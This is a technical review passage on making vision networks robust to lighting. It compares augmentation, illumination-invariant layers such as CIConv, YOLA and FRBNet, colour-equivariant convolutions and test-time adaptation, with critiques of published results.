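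To test the trained network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output. Adding the second task raised accuracy on ImageNet from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent, averaged over three runs. Accuracy at naming objects in ExDark's dim photographs rose from 28.7 to 28.9 per cent, which is within the variation between runs, and reached 29.9 per cent when the classifier used only the part of the output devoted to content. Accuracy at recognising the type of lighting rose from 50.1 to 52.8 per cent, but there is only weak evidence that the network became better at recognising objects in poor light.

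When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered light with edits of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma (the exponent in a tone curve), the gain from the second task shrank to about half a point, also within the variation between runs. They conclude such edits are a limited substitute for realistic light. This is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair. The networks trained on edited views of the house scored 18.0 and 18.4 per cent, lower than those trained on rendered light, but their test was labelled "small ImageNet". Elsewhere in the paper, that name refers to a classifier trained on only 50 pictures per class, which would by itself lower the scores.

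Edits did help in another experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues trained a network on labelled ImageNet pictures to name both the object and the edit applied to the picture. It named 43.5 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 42.3 per cent for a network trained only to name objects. All these networks learned from about 100,000 scenes or pictures, far fewer than current encoders use, so it is uncertain whether the gains would persist at a larger scale.

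### Letting software choose the alterations

Developers may not know which alterations to use when training a network. AutoAugment, an early method for choosing them, searches for the mixture that gives the best accuracy on validation pictures. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) cites marked gains on ImageNet-C from this method. But AutoAugment's alterations include changes of brightness and contrast, which are also two of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so its scores on those two partly reflect training on similar changes.

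Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, trained a second network to make the pictures difficult. It looks at each training picture and picks a change of light, a change of texture, a local distortion and the region to alter. It earns a reward of

$$R = L_{\text{det}} - 10\,(1 - \text{SSIM})$$

where L_det is the detector's loss on the altered picture. SSIM is a measure of similarity that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The first term favours alterations that confuse the detector, and the second stops the network from destroying the seedlings altogether. The detector trains on the original and the altered pictures, and the second network is no longer needed once training ends.

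Training on a wider range of light and colour raised YOLOv3's average precision, at an overlap threshold of 0.50, from 90.7 to 91.6 per cent on the darkest and brightest tenths of the pictures from a camera platform in a garlic field. On a test set with equal numbers of dark, medium and bright pictures, it rose from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. Training took 3.06 hours instead of 0.78, but the trained model still processed each picture in 19.8 milliseconds.

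The baseline had no augmentation, so these gains don't show that a learned choice beats a random one. A closer comparison is a version in which the second network received random rewards, which scored 90.9. Rewarding the network for the detector's loss alone gave 91.0, and adding the similarity term raised the score to 91.6. In the full method, the network altered the whole picture 96.5 per cent of the time and chose brightness as its light adjustment 87.5 per cent of the time. Randomly varying brightness within a few well-chosen ranges might therefore score nearly as well in a fraction of the training time, but Lee and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

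### When a network learns to ignore colour

Strong augmentation can make a network look robust because it has stopped using colour. Watanabe and colleagues found this in models that control a robot arm from camera pictures and a written instruction. They trained one version of such a model, SmolVLA, on unaltered pictures and another on pictures with very wide jitter, which shifted hue by up to 180 degrees and multiplied brightness by 0.2 to 3.0 and saturation by 0 to 4.

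The most harmful coloured spotlight found by a search in a simulator lowered the ordinary model's success rate on a set of object-handling tasks from 89.4 per cent to zero, while the model trained with jitter succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time. This result alone would favour training with jitter.

The ordinary model's success rate fell to 10.0 per cent when the camera pictures were converted to greyscale. The other model succeeded in 90.5 per cent of greyscale trials and 89.8 per cent of colour trials, so it evidently did not use colour. This did no harm in these tasks, because shape and position were enough to identify the objects.

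Watanabe and colleagues tested whether it mattered elsewhere by telling a real robot arm to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The table gives success rates in per cent over 80 trials.

| Training of SmolVLA | Ordinary light | Coloured spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| Wide jitter | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Wide jitter with hue fixed | 95.0 | 88.8 |

In ordinary light, the model trained with wide jitter succeeded 39 times and failed 41 times. In 37 of the failures it took the ball of the wrong colour, so its choice between the balls was about as accurate as a random guess.

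Watanabe and colleagues' remedy, ChromaGuard (last row), leaves hue unchanged but still varies brightness and saturation widely. A model trained this way never took the wrong ball in ordinary light. A version that left hue unchanged but used the narrow default ranges for brightness and saturation succeeded in only 45.0 per cent of trials under the spotlight, so the wide ranges mattered too. With a red and a pink object, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the ChromaGuard model still succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials in ordinary light and 72.5 per cent under the spotlight. In this test, every failure under the spotlight happened because the model chose the wrong colour.

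The benefit was much less clear for a second model, π0.5. Its success rate in ordinary light was 47.5 per cent with unaltered pictures and 51.3 per cent with the remedy, a difference well within the margin of error, about 11 points. The model often confused the colours even without jitter, and no augmentation fixed this.

Training without hue changes protects against a coloured spotlight even though the spotlight shifts hue, perhaps because the automatic white balance in the robot's cameras removed part of the tint. A camera with locked white balance could record a stronger colour cast, and this training has not been tested with such a camera. Training with emulated white-balance errors might suit it better, because these errors vary colour only about as much as real cameras do.

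The owner of a classifier can compare each class's accuracy on colour images and greyscale copies, before and after adding colour augmentation. If the gap for fruit narrows because greyscale accuracy has risen, the network has learned to use other cues as well as colour. The augmentation has gone too far if the gap narrows because accuracy in colour has fallen. That harm won't show unless the test set includes pairs that differ only in colour, such as ripe and unripe tomatoes.

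### Stained tissue from different hospitals

In pathology, colour helps with diagnosis, but it also varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. Laboratories commonly stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The amount of dye, the thickness of the slice and the scanner all differ between hospitals. To test how well classifiers handle these differences, Camelyon17-WILDS, a public collection of lymph-node images, keeps the training hospitals separate from the one used for the final test.

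Dye absorbs light, so a stronger stain doesn't act like a dimmer lamp. In each colour channel, the share of light that passes through the slide is

$$T = 10^{-(h\,a_h + e\,a_e)}$$

where h and e are the amounts of the two dyes and a_h and a_e how strongly each absorbs that colour. Suppose a spot lets through 50 per cent of red light and 20 per cent of green. With one and a half times as much of both dyes, it lets through 35 per cent of red and 9 per cent of green. Green falls by more than half and red by less than a third, so a brightness change can't reproduce the effect.

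Stain normalisation estimates h and e at every pixel and rescales them to match a reference slide. It has to run on every new slide, and it can fail in the same way as automatic white balance. If a slice contains few nuclei, the software may treat the lack of haematoxylin as a weak stain and exaggerate what there is. Stain augmentation instead multiplies h and e by random factors during training, so new slides need no adjustment. The risk, as with the robot arm, is that too wide a range would train the network to ignore dark nuclei, which can be a sign of cancer.

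A laboratory can compare the two methods by training one network with each and testing both on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals differ in patients and scanners as well as in stain, so the laboratory should also test both networks on digitally restained copies of the same slides, so that only the stain differs.

### Larger and more varied training sets

The owner can also start from an encoder already trained on a much larger collection of pictures, instead of altering pictures. DINOv2-g was far more accurate on the auto-exposed photographs of prints than even the heavily augmented ResNet-50. But it is also a far larger network trained with a different method, so the larger collection may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

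More training pictures help only if they include the kinds the network will have to recognise. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, training first on about 14 million pictures, ten times the usual number, lowered a ResNet-50's error rate on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects only from 63.9 to 62.8 per cent. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it to 53.2 per cent without any new pictures. Training on about a billion Instagram pictures did help with renditions, but Instagram contains many renditions. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was still more robust than the network trained on the Instagram pictures.

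*ImageNet-D* (2024), which tests networks on pictures from an image generator, reports the opposite. AugMix and DeepAugment either did not improve results or made them worse, whereas training on a larger dataset helped a ConvNeXt network. Augmentation and broad training evidently protect against different changes, and a network's owner can use both.

Even a collection of a billion web images may include few taken at the exposures a night camera produces, because people discard so many badly lit pictures. Most suppliers don't publish a breakdown by light level, so the owner has to run the lighting tests on the encoder to find out how well it handles poor light. The owner should repeat the tests after retraining the encoder on their own pictures. If those pictures were all taken on well-lit days, the retrained network may do worse at night than the original encoder.

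## Changing the network's layers or adapting it in use

Besides widening the training data, an owner who can retrain a network can change its layers to cancel part of the effect of lighting before it reaches the rest of the network. An owner who can't retrain may still be able to use test-time adaptation, which adjusts the trained network during use and needs no labels. But this method depends on conditions that many cameras don't meet, and in a test on real photographs it made results worse more often than it improved them.

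### Ratios of neighbouring pixels

The difference between two pixels shrinks as the light dims, but their ratio doesn't. If two neighbouring pixels reflect shares R₁ and R₂ of the same light ℓ in one colour channel, then

$$\frac{I_1}{I_2} = \frac{\ell R_1}{\ell R_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}$$

$$\log I_1 - \log I_2 = \log R_1 - \log R_2$$

A network can use the second line by taking the logarithm of every pixel value and then applying filters whose weights add up to zero. The cancellation still works if the pixel values have been through a pure power curve, because the curve only raises the ratio to a fixed power.

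The toy unit's object and background have linear values of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3. Halving the exposure doesn't change this ratio. With five times the light, both values clip at 1 and the ratio falls to 1. A thin haze that adds 0.1 to both original values lowers the ratio to 2.3 but leaves the toy unit's difference unchanged.

Noise changes the ratio most in low light. If the two pixels collect 300 and 100 electrons in the simulated camera from the first section, noise changes their ratio by about 13 per cent. After a loss of 4.47 stops, they collect 13.5 and 4.5 electrons on average, and the typical noise on the darker pixel is 5.4 electrons. About one in five readings of that pixel is then zero or negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Software usually adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, but this makes the result depend on the light again.

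The ratio also changes if a shadow falls on only one of the two pixels. Comparing two colours at once removes this weakness. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, start from the ratio

$$M = \frac{r_1\, b_2}{r_2\, b_1}$$

where r and b are the red and blue values of pixels 1 and 2. A neutral shadow on pixel 1 divides r₁ and b₁ by the same number, so M stays the same. A lamp with little red divides r₁ and r₂ by the same number, which also cancels.

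However, this ratio discards a lot of information. A white letter might have red and blue values of 0.8, and the black sign behind it might have values of 0.04. M is then 1, the same as for a blank sheet, so a network that received only such ratios couldn't read the sign.

### CIConv and its edge detectors

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, put cancellations of this kind into a layer called CIConv, which goes in front of an ordinary convolutional network. The layer first converts red, green and blue into three quantities: the brightness E, a contrast between red and blue, and a contrast between green and the other two. It then measures how they change from pixel to pixel. One of its edge detectors, W, divides each change by the local brightness:

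$$W^2 = \sum_{q}\left[\left(\frac{q_x}{E}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{q_y}{E}\right)^2\right]$$

Here q stands for each of the three quantities in turn, and q_x and q_y are its horizontal and vertical changes. Halving the light halves both q_x and E, so W stays the same. The layer takes the logarithm of W², subtracts its mean over the picture and divides by its standard deviation.

Before measuring the changes, the layer smooths the picture over a distance of 2^s pixels. The network learns s during training, along with its other weights. A small s keeps fine detail and noise, while a large one suppresses both. In tests with s fixed, a poorly chosen value lowered accuracy. The learned value was best for daytime pictures and also for night ones.

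Lengyel and colleagues first tested the layer on rendered objects in ten classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on images lit by one lamp at 6,500 kelvin, then tested them at different lamp strengths and at colour temperatures from 1,900 to 20,000 kelvin. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped quickly as the lighting differed more from the training conditions. The networks with CIConv were more stable, and the one using W did best throughout.

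For real photographs, they assembled CODaN, which has 10,000 daytime training pictures in ten classes and separate test sets for day and night. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| First stage of the network | Changes it cancels | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour input | None | 80.4 | 48.3 |
| Brightness only, no colour | None | 80.7 | 51.4 |
| Edge detector E | None | 79.8 | 50.0 |
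| Edge detector W | Strength of the light | 81.5 | 59.7 |
| Edge detector C | Strength of the light, shading | 78.0 | 53.4 |
| Edge detector N | Strength and colour of the light, shading | 77.4 | 52.0 |
| Edge detector H | Strength of the light, shading, highlights | 75.2 | 50.5 |

Of the four invariant detectors, W cancels the least variation in lighting. It also improves accuracy at night the most, by 11 points, without reducing it by day. The other three miss edges between surfaces with little colour, such as the white letter on the black sign, and they seem to amplify noise in dark areas.

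Adding the layer to colour jitter works better than jitter alone. Without jitter in training, the ordinary network scored 36.0 per cent at night and the network with W scored 53.6. With jitter, they scored 48.3 and 59.7. Normalising each colour picture without an edge detector gave only about 42 per cent.

The 32-point gap between day and night may reflect differences in framing and subject as well as darkness, because CODaN combines pictures from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark. The comparison between first stages is fairer because every network was tested on the same night pictures.

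W also helped networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In networks trained only on daytime streets, it raised the overlap between predicted and true areas from 34.1 to 41.6 per cent on one set of night pictures and from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent on another. The best method that also used night pictures in training reached 49.4 and 42.5 per cent. These results are from 2021, and later methods for dim light have outperformed CIConv.

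### Learning reflectance from synthetic darkness

Du, Shi and Deng (2023), in *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, compared CIConv with their own method, DAI-Net, at detecting faces. They trained on the well-lit pictures in WIDER FACE and tested on the night pictures in DARK FACE, which show mostly tiny faces. The face detector DSFD scored an mAP of 16.1 per cent, CIConv 18.4 and DAI-Net 28.0.

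DAI-Net changes how the detector is trained and adds nothing to it in use. During training, it makes a dark copy of each picture. A small extra branch on the detector's early layers learns to predict the reflectance, which should be the same in the original and the copy. A separate network, trained beforehand to split pictures into reflectance and light, supplies the target reflectance. Training also penalises differences between the early layers' outputs for the two pictures.

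DAI-Net also checks the split by swapping the two predicted reflectances. If the split is right, multiplying the bright copy's reflectance by the dark copy's light should reproduce the dark picture. DAI-Net splits this rebuilt picture again and compares the new reflectance with the first one. The extra branch is removed after training, so the detector runs at its original speed.

Du and colleagues report that training the detector directly on the synthetic dark pictures gave much worse results than training it on the well-lit ones. The same synthetic pictures can therefore help or harm, depending on how they are used in training. Further training on the real labelled pictures in DARK FACE gave far better results than the synthetic or well-lit pictures did, with DSFD scoring 46.0 per cent and DAI-Net 52.9.

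### Ratio layers for detectors

Hong and colleagues' method, YOLA, is for owners who already have labelled dark pictures. It replaces the fixed ratio of two pixels with learned filters. For a filter w and the red and blue channels, the output is

$$f = w * \log r - w * \log b$$

where the star stands for convolution, and YOLA does the same for the other two pairs of channels. After each training step it subtracts the filter's mean, so that the weights always add up to zero. A further stage combines the outputs with the original picture and passes the result to the detector.

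Filter weights that add up to zero may not cancel the lighting if the positive weights lie on one side of a large filter and the negative ones on the other, because the light can differ between the two sides. Hong and colleagues therefore add a penalty when applying a power curve to the image changes the output. A power curve multiplies the logarithms of all the pixel values by the same number, so the penalty mostly discourages strong outputs and tests the cancellation only indirectly.

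Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *FRBNet* that real night scenes contain street lamps, headlights and their reflections. They write each pixel as D(1 + h), where D is the ordinary reflected light and h is the strength of a highlight relative to D. The ratio of red to green then contains the factor (1 + h_r)/(1 + h_g), which cancels only if h is the same in both channels.

FRBNet takes the difference between the logarithms of each pair of colour channels and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses that difference as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. Uniform lighting appears mainly in the coarse patterns, and edges appear mainly in the finer ones. FRBNet removes the overall average, learns how much of the pattern at each scale and direction to keep, reverses the transform and combines the result with the original image.

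The derivation of this filter uses the approximation log(1 + h) ≈ h. This gives 0.1 instead of 0.095 when h = 0.1, and 1 instead of 0.69 when h = 1. Sun and colleagues assume that h stays below 1. A headlight reflected in a wet road can be many times brighter than the road, so the derivation doesn't apply to the worst highlights, though the trained filter may still work on some of them.

They compared the methods on ExDark and on DARK FACE. The table gives mAP50 in per cent.

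| Detector and pictures | No added method | DAI-Net | YOLA | FRBNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, ExDark | 71.0 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| YOLOv3, DARK FACE | 54.8 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| TOOD, ExDark | 72.5 | – | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| TOOD, DARK FACE | 57.0 | – | 63.2 | 65.1 |

YOLA adds 1.5 to 6.2 points and FRBNet adds 2.9 to 8.1. With TOOD on ExDark, their scores are almost the same. Hong and colleagues report higher scores on DARK FACE, 62.1 per cent for TOOD alone and 67.4 per cent with YOLA, but they split the dataset differently. Each layer has only 8,000 to 9,000 weights. FRBNet slows YOLOv3 from about 96 to 90 images a second.

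Some of the gains seem to come from having another trainable stage rather than from cancelling the light. YOLA also raised TOOD's score on ordinary COCO pictures, from 41.7 to 42.3 on the strict version of AP, almost as much as on brightened ones (40.5 to 41.2). In Sun and colleagues' tests, a learned frequency filter without any ratio between channels accounted for 1.5 of the 3.9 points gained with YOLOv3 on ExDark, and 5.0 of the 8.1 gained with TOOD on DARK FACE.

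Removing YOLA's rule that the weights add up to zero lowered the score by only half a point on either dataset. This result is inconclusive, because subtracting one channel from another cancels a neutral change in brightness even without the rule, which is needed only to cancel the colour of the light.

YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and TOOD from 2021. Newer detectors will probably gain less than these tables suggest, since Huang and colleagues' enhancement system helped them much less than it helped YOLOv3, though this needs testing for each detector.

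### Sharing filters across hues

Colour-equivariant networks address a different problem: objects in colours that are rare in the training pictures. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained mostly on red cars that struggles with the same car in blue. In a colour-equivariant network, the first layer applies each filter several times, rotating the filter's colours around the colour wheel in equal steps. Every copy uses the same trained weights, so what the filter learns about shape from red cars also applies to green and blue ones.

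With three steps of 120 degrees, turning a filter just moves its weights from one colour channel to the next. Take a filter with weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for red, green and blue. On a red surface with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, its three copies produce

$$(0.6,\ -0.3,\ -0.3)$$

If the surface were green, with values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, they would produce

$$(-0.3,\ 0.6,\ -0.3)$$

The numbers are the same but have moved one place, so the output is equivariant. Later layers can determine the colour from the position of the 0.6. A network that keeps only the largest of the three numbers outputs 0.6 in both cases, so its output is invariant and no longer contains the colour information.

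An experiment with coloured digits measured how much that loss reduces accuracy. Networks had to identify both the digit and its colour (red, green or blue), giving 30 classes. The 1,514 training pictures were spread very unevenly across the classes, and the test pictures were spread evenly. The equivariant network was right 91.4 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 71.6 per cent. A version of the equivariant network that discarded hue at the end scored 29.4 per cent, and a network given greyscale pictures scored 24.2 per cent. Both scores are below the 33 per cent expected from reading every digit correctly and guessing its colour.

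The task favours the equivariant design, because shape and colour are independent and both matter. If colour were unrelated to the class, an invariant network would lose no useful information. Lengyel and colleagues also shifted the hue of flower photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 fell drastically, while that of the equivariant version fell less.

With three hues and filters of 3 × 3 pixels, these layers need about four times as many multiplications as ordinary layers of equal width, and a third more weights, according to the formulas in the same work. Subtracting a different mean from each colour channel of the input breaks the equivariance, so all three channels must share one mean and one standard deviation.

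Another limit is clipping, because rotating a colour's hue in steps other than 120 degrees can push a value outside the permitted range. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) measured how well the rotation could be undone, and found an error above 7 per cent for every number of steps except one and three. Its method avoids this error by rotating the image's hues instead of the filter's, and also has versions for saturation and lightness.

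Neither design guarantees anything under a coloured lamp, because a lamp doesn't rotate hues around the colour wheel. If the lamp emits half as much red, the red surface becomes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the three copies produce 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the outputs shrink instead of moving between copies. Lengyel and colleagues mention another design that fits lamps better, in which adding a constant to a colour channel adds the same constant to the output. A lamp has this effect on the input if the input is logarithmic, because it then adds a constant to each channel.

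### How much colour to keep

The right amount of invariance depends on the classes. CIConv passes on a single channel of edge strengths, so later layers can't use colour to separate a ripe tomato from an unripe one of the same shape. The ten classes in CODaN are common objects, and using W did not reduce daytime accuracy on them. The same layer could greatly reduce accuracy on food, which GoogLeNet often misclassified in greyscale.

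A network can take both the edge map and the original picture as input. When the 2021 group simply stacked the two, accuracy fell. YOLA and FRBNet first pass each through its own convolution and train the combination on dark pictures, and their scores rose. The original picture restores colour but also sensitivity to light, so the network may still depend on values that change with the lamp. The owner can check this by testing under a coloured light that was absent from training.

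### Recomputing the batch statistics

Test-time adaptation leaves the layers as they are. The simplest kind works on batch normalisation. The stored mean and standard deviation no longer fit once the light has changed, so the method measures them again on incoming pictures:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2 + \alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

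A small α moves the stored figures gradually towards those of the current batch, and α = 1 replaces them completely. The method needs no labels and leaves all the trained weights unchanged.

On the CODaN night pictures, replacing the batch-normalisation statistics for every batch raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 48.3 to 55.6 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from W. Lengyel and colleagues point out that this method needs large batches in which all classes are evenly represented. CODaN suits it well because the night set contains 300 pictures of each class, all dark.

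The method works only on networks with batch normalisation. Most transformers use layer normalisation, which has no stored figures to replace.

### Minimising entropy

TENT, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β, the learned numbers in each batch-normalisation layer. Without labels it can't measure errors, so it reduces the network's uncertainty instead. For softmax outputs p_k, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy

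$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

After each batch, TENT moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \beta}$$

where η sets the size of the step. Outputs of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for bee, wasp and fly have an entropy of 1.03. If the step changes them to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61.

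That helps only if the picture shows a bee. Outputs of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 have an even lower entropy, 0.52, so a confident "wasp" would meet the method's goal just as well. The lowest possible entropy is zero, and a network can reach it by giving every picture the same label with complete certainty, a failure that researchers call collapse.

TENT also tends to raise confidence scores, so a detector whose threshold was fixed before adaptation may produce more false alarms afterwards.

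### Results on the re-photographed pictures

Baek and colleagues tested three such methods on two small networks, using photographs taken with auto-exposure. The first method replaces the stored figures with those of the current batch, the second updates them gradually, and the third is TENT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and photographs | No adaptation | Current batch | Gradual update | TENT |
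|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, screen | 39.2 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-18, prints | 13.1 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, screen | 42.6 | 31.9 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, prints | 19.9 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

Adaptation improved only ResNet-18's score on the prints, by 3 to 7 points. ResNet-18 lost 5 to 8.5 points on the screen photographs, and EfficientNet-B0 did not improve in any test. Elsewhere, the same work gives EfficientNet-B0's unadapted score on the screen photographs as 51.2 per cent, which would make its losses larger. The best result on the prints, 20.0 per cent, is still well below the 34.6 per cent that ResNet-18 reached with Lens.

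Auto-exposure may explain the accuracy losses on the screen photographs. It already keeps average brightness near a target, so the photographs may share no large shift for new statistics to remove. In that case, replacing the statistics mainly adds random variation from the batch. Accuracy on the prints was much lower to begin with, and they may have shared a larger shift.

The experiment can't confirm this, because Baek and colleagues give neither the batch size nor the mixture of lamps and classes in each batch. They also describe TENT both as acting on the batch-normalisation layers and as updating all of the network's parameters. Updating all the parameters could do more damage. The results are a good reason to test adaptation before relying on it, but they don't show that it fails in general.

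### When the light changes from frame to frame

These methods first need a large batch of varied pictures. If a channel's average varies between pictures with a standard deviation of d, its mean over n unrelated pictures has a typical error of d/√n, which is half of d for four pictures and an eighth of d for 64. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 64 of them may carry little more information than one.

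A balanced mixture of classes matters because the mean can otherwise include the channel's response to the object itself. Suppose a channel outputs 3 wherever there is a wheel, and every frame from a camera at a lorry park contains wheels. The new mean moves towards 3, and subtracting it removes much of the evidence for a lorry.

The third condition is that the same steady change affects every picture in the batch. In the earlier normalisation example, a channel produced 1 and 3 in normal light and 0.5 and 1.5 at half the light. A batch containing both pictures has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Normalisation then gives −0.5 and 1.6 for the bright picture, and −1.1 and 0 for the dark one. ReLU turns both dark values into 0, so the feature is still missing from the dark picture, and the bright picture's values have changed even though its lighting was normal.

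Gradual updating helps with small batches but reacts slowly. With α = 0.1, the stored figures need 22 batches to cover 90 per cent of a sudden change. At 64 frames a batch and 30 frames a second, that takes 47 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 940 metres. The car would leave most tunnels before the network had adapted to the dark, and would return to daylight with the stored figures partly adjusted to the tunnel.

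TENT's errors can also accumulate. A few confident mistakes in the tunnel alter γ and β, and the altered network then labels the next frames. Baek and colleagues warn that rapid changes can make such methods collapse.

One solution is to treat each picture separately. CIConv does this by normalising each one with its own mean and spread. Im and colleagues' MVP also handles each scene separately, but it needs a still scene, so it doesn't help the car in the tunnel.

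For a moving camera, the owner could store separate batch statistics for a few known conditions, such as daylight, street lamps and tunnels, and use the camera's exposure settings to switch between them. The owner would measure each set in advance on a large, varied collection of unlabelled pictures. With this method, the weights stay fixed, the owner can test the network with each set before use, and the network adjusts to a change in lighting within a frame or two.

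### Choosing a method

| Situation | First choice | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dark pictures, retraining possible | Train further on those pictures, then add YOLA or FRBNet | Gain over the further training alone |
| No dark pictures, retraining possible, colour unimportant | CIConv with detector W, together with colour jitter | Accuracy by day for each class |
| No dark pictures, retraining possible, colour important | DAI-Net | Pairs of objects that differ only in colour |
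| Objects in colours rare in training, colour important | Colour-equivariant layers | Accuracy under real coloured lamps, and speed |
| No retraining, large and varied batches, one steady light | New batch statistics | Accuracy beside an unadapted copy |
| No retraining, single frames or changing light | Fixed weights, with a correction to the exposure or the image | Recall at each light level |

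Anyone planning to adapt a network in use should first test it against an unadapted copy on a recording from the intended camera, played in its original order. The recording should include a change of light and a return to normal. If the adapted network does worse than the copy after the light returns to normal, the owner should restore the original weights and statistics whenever the light changes, or switch adaptation off.
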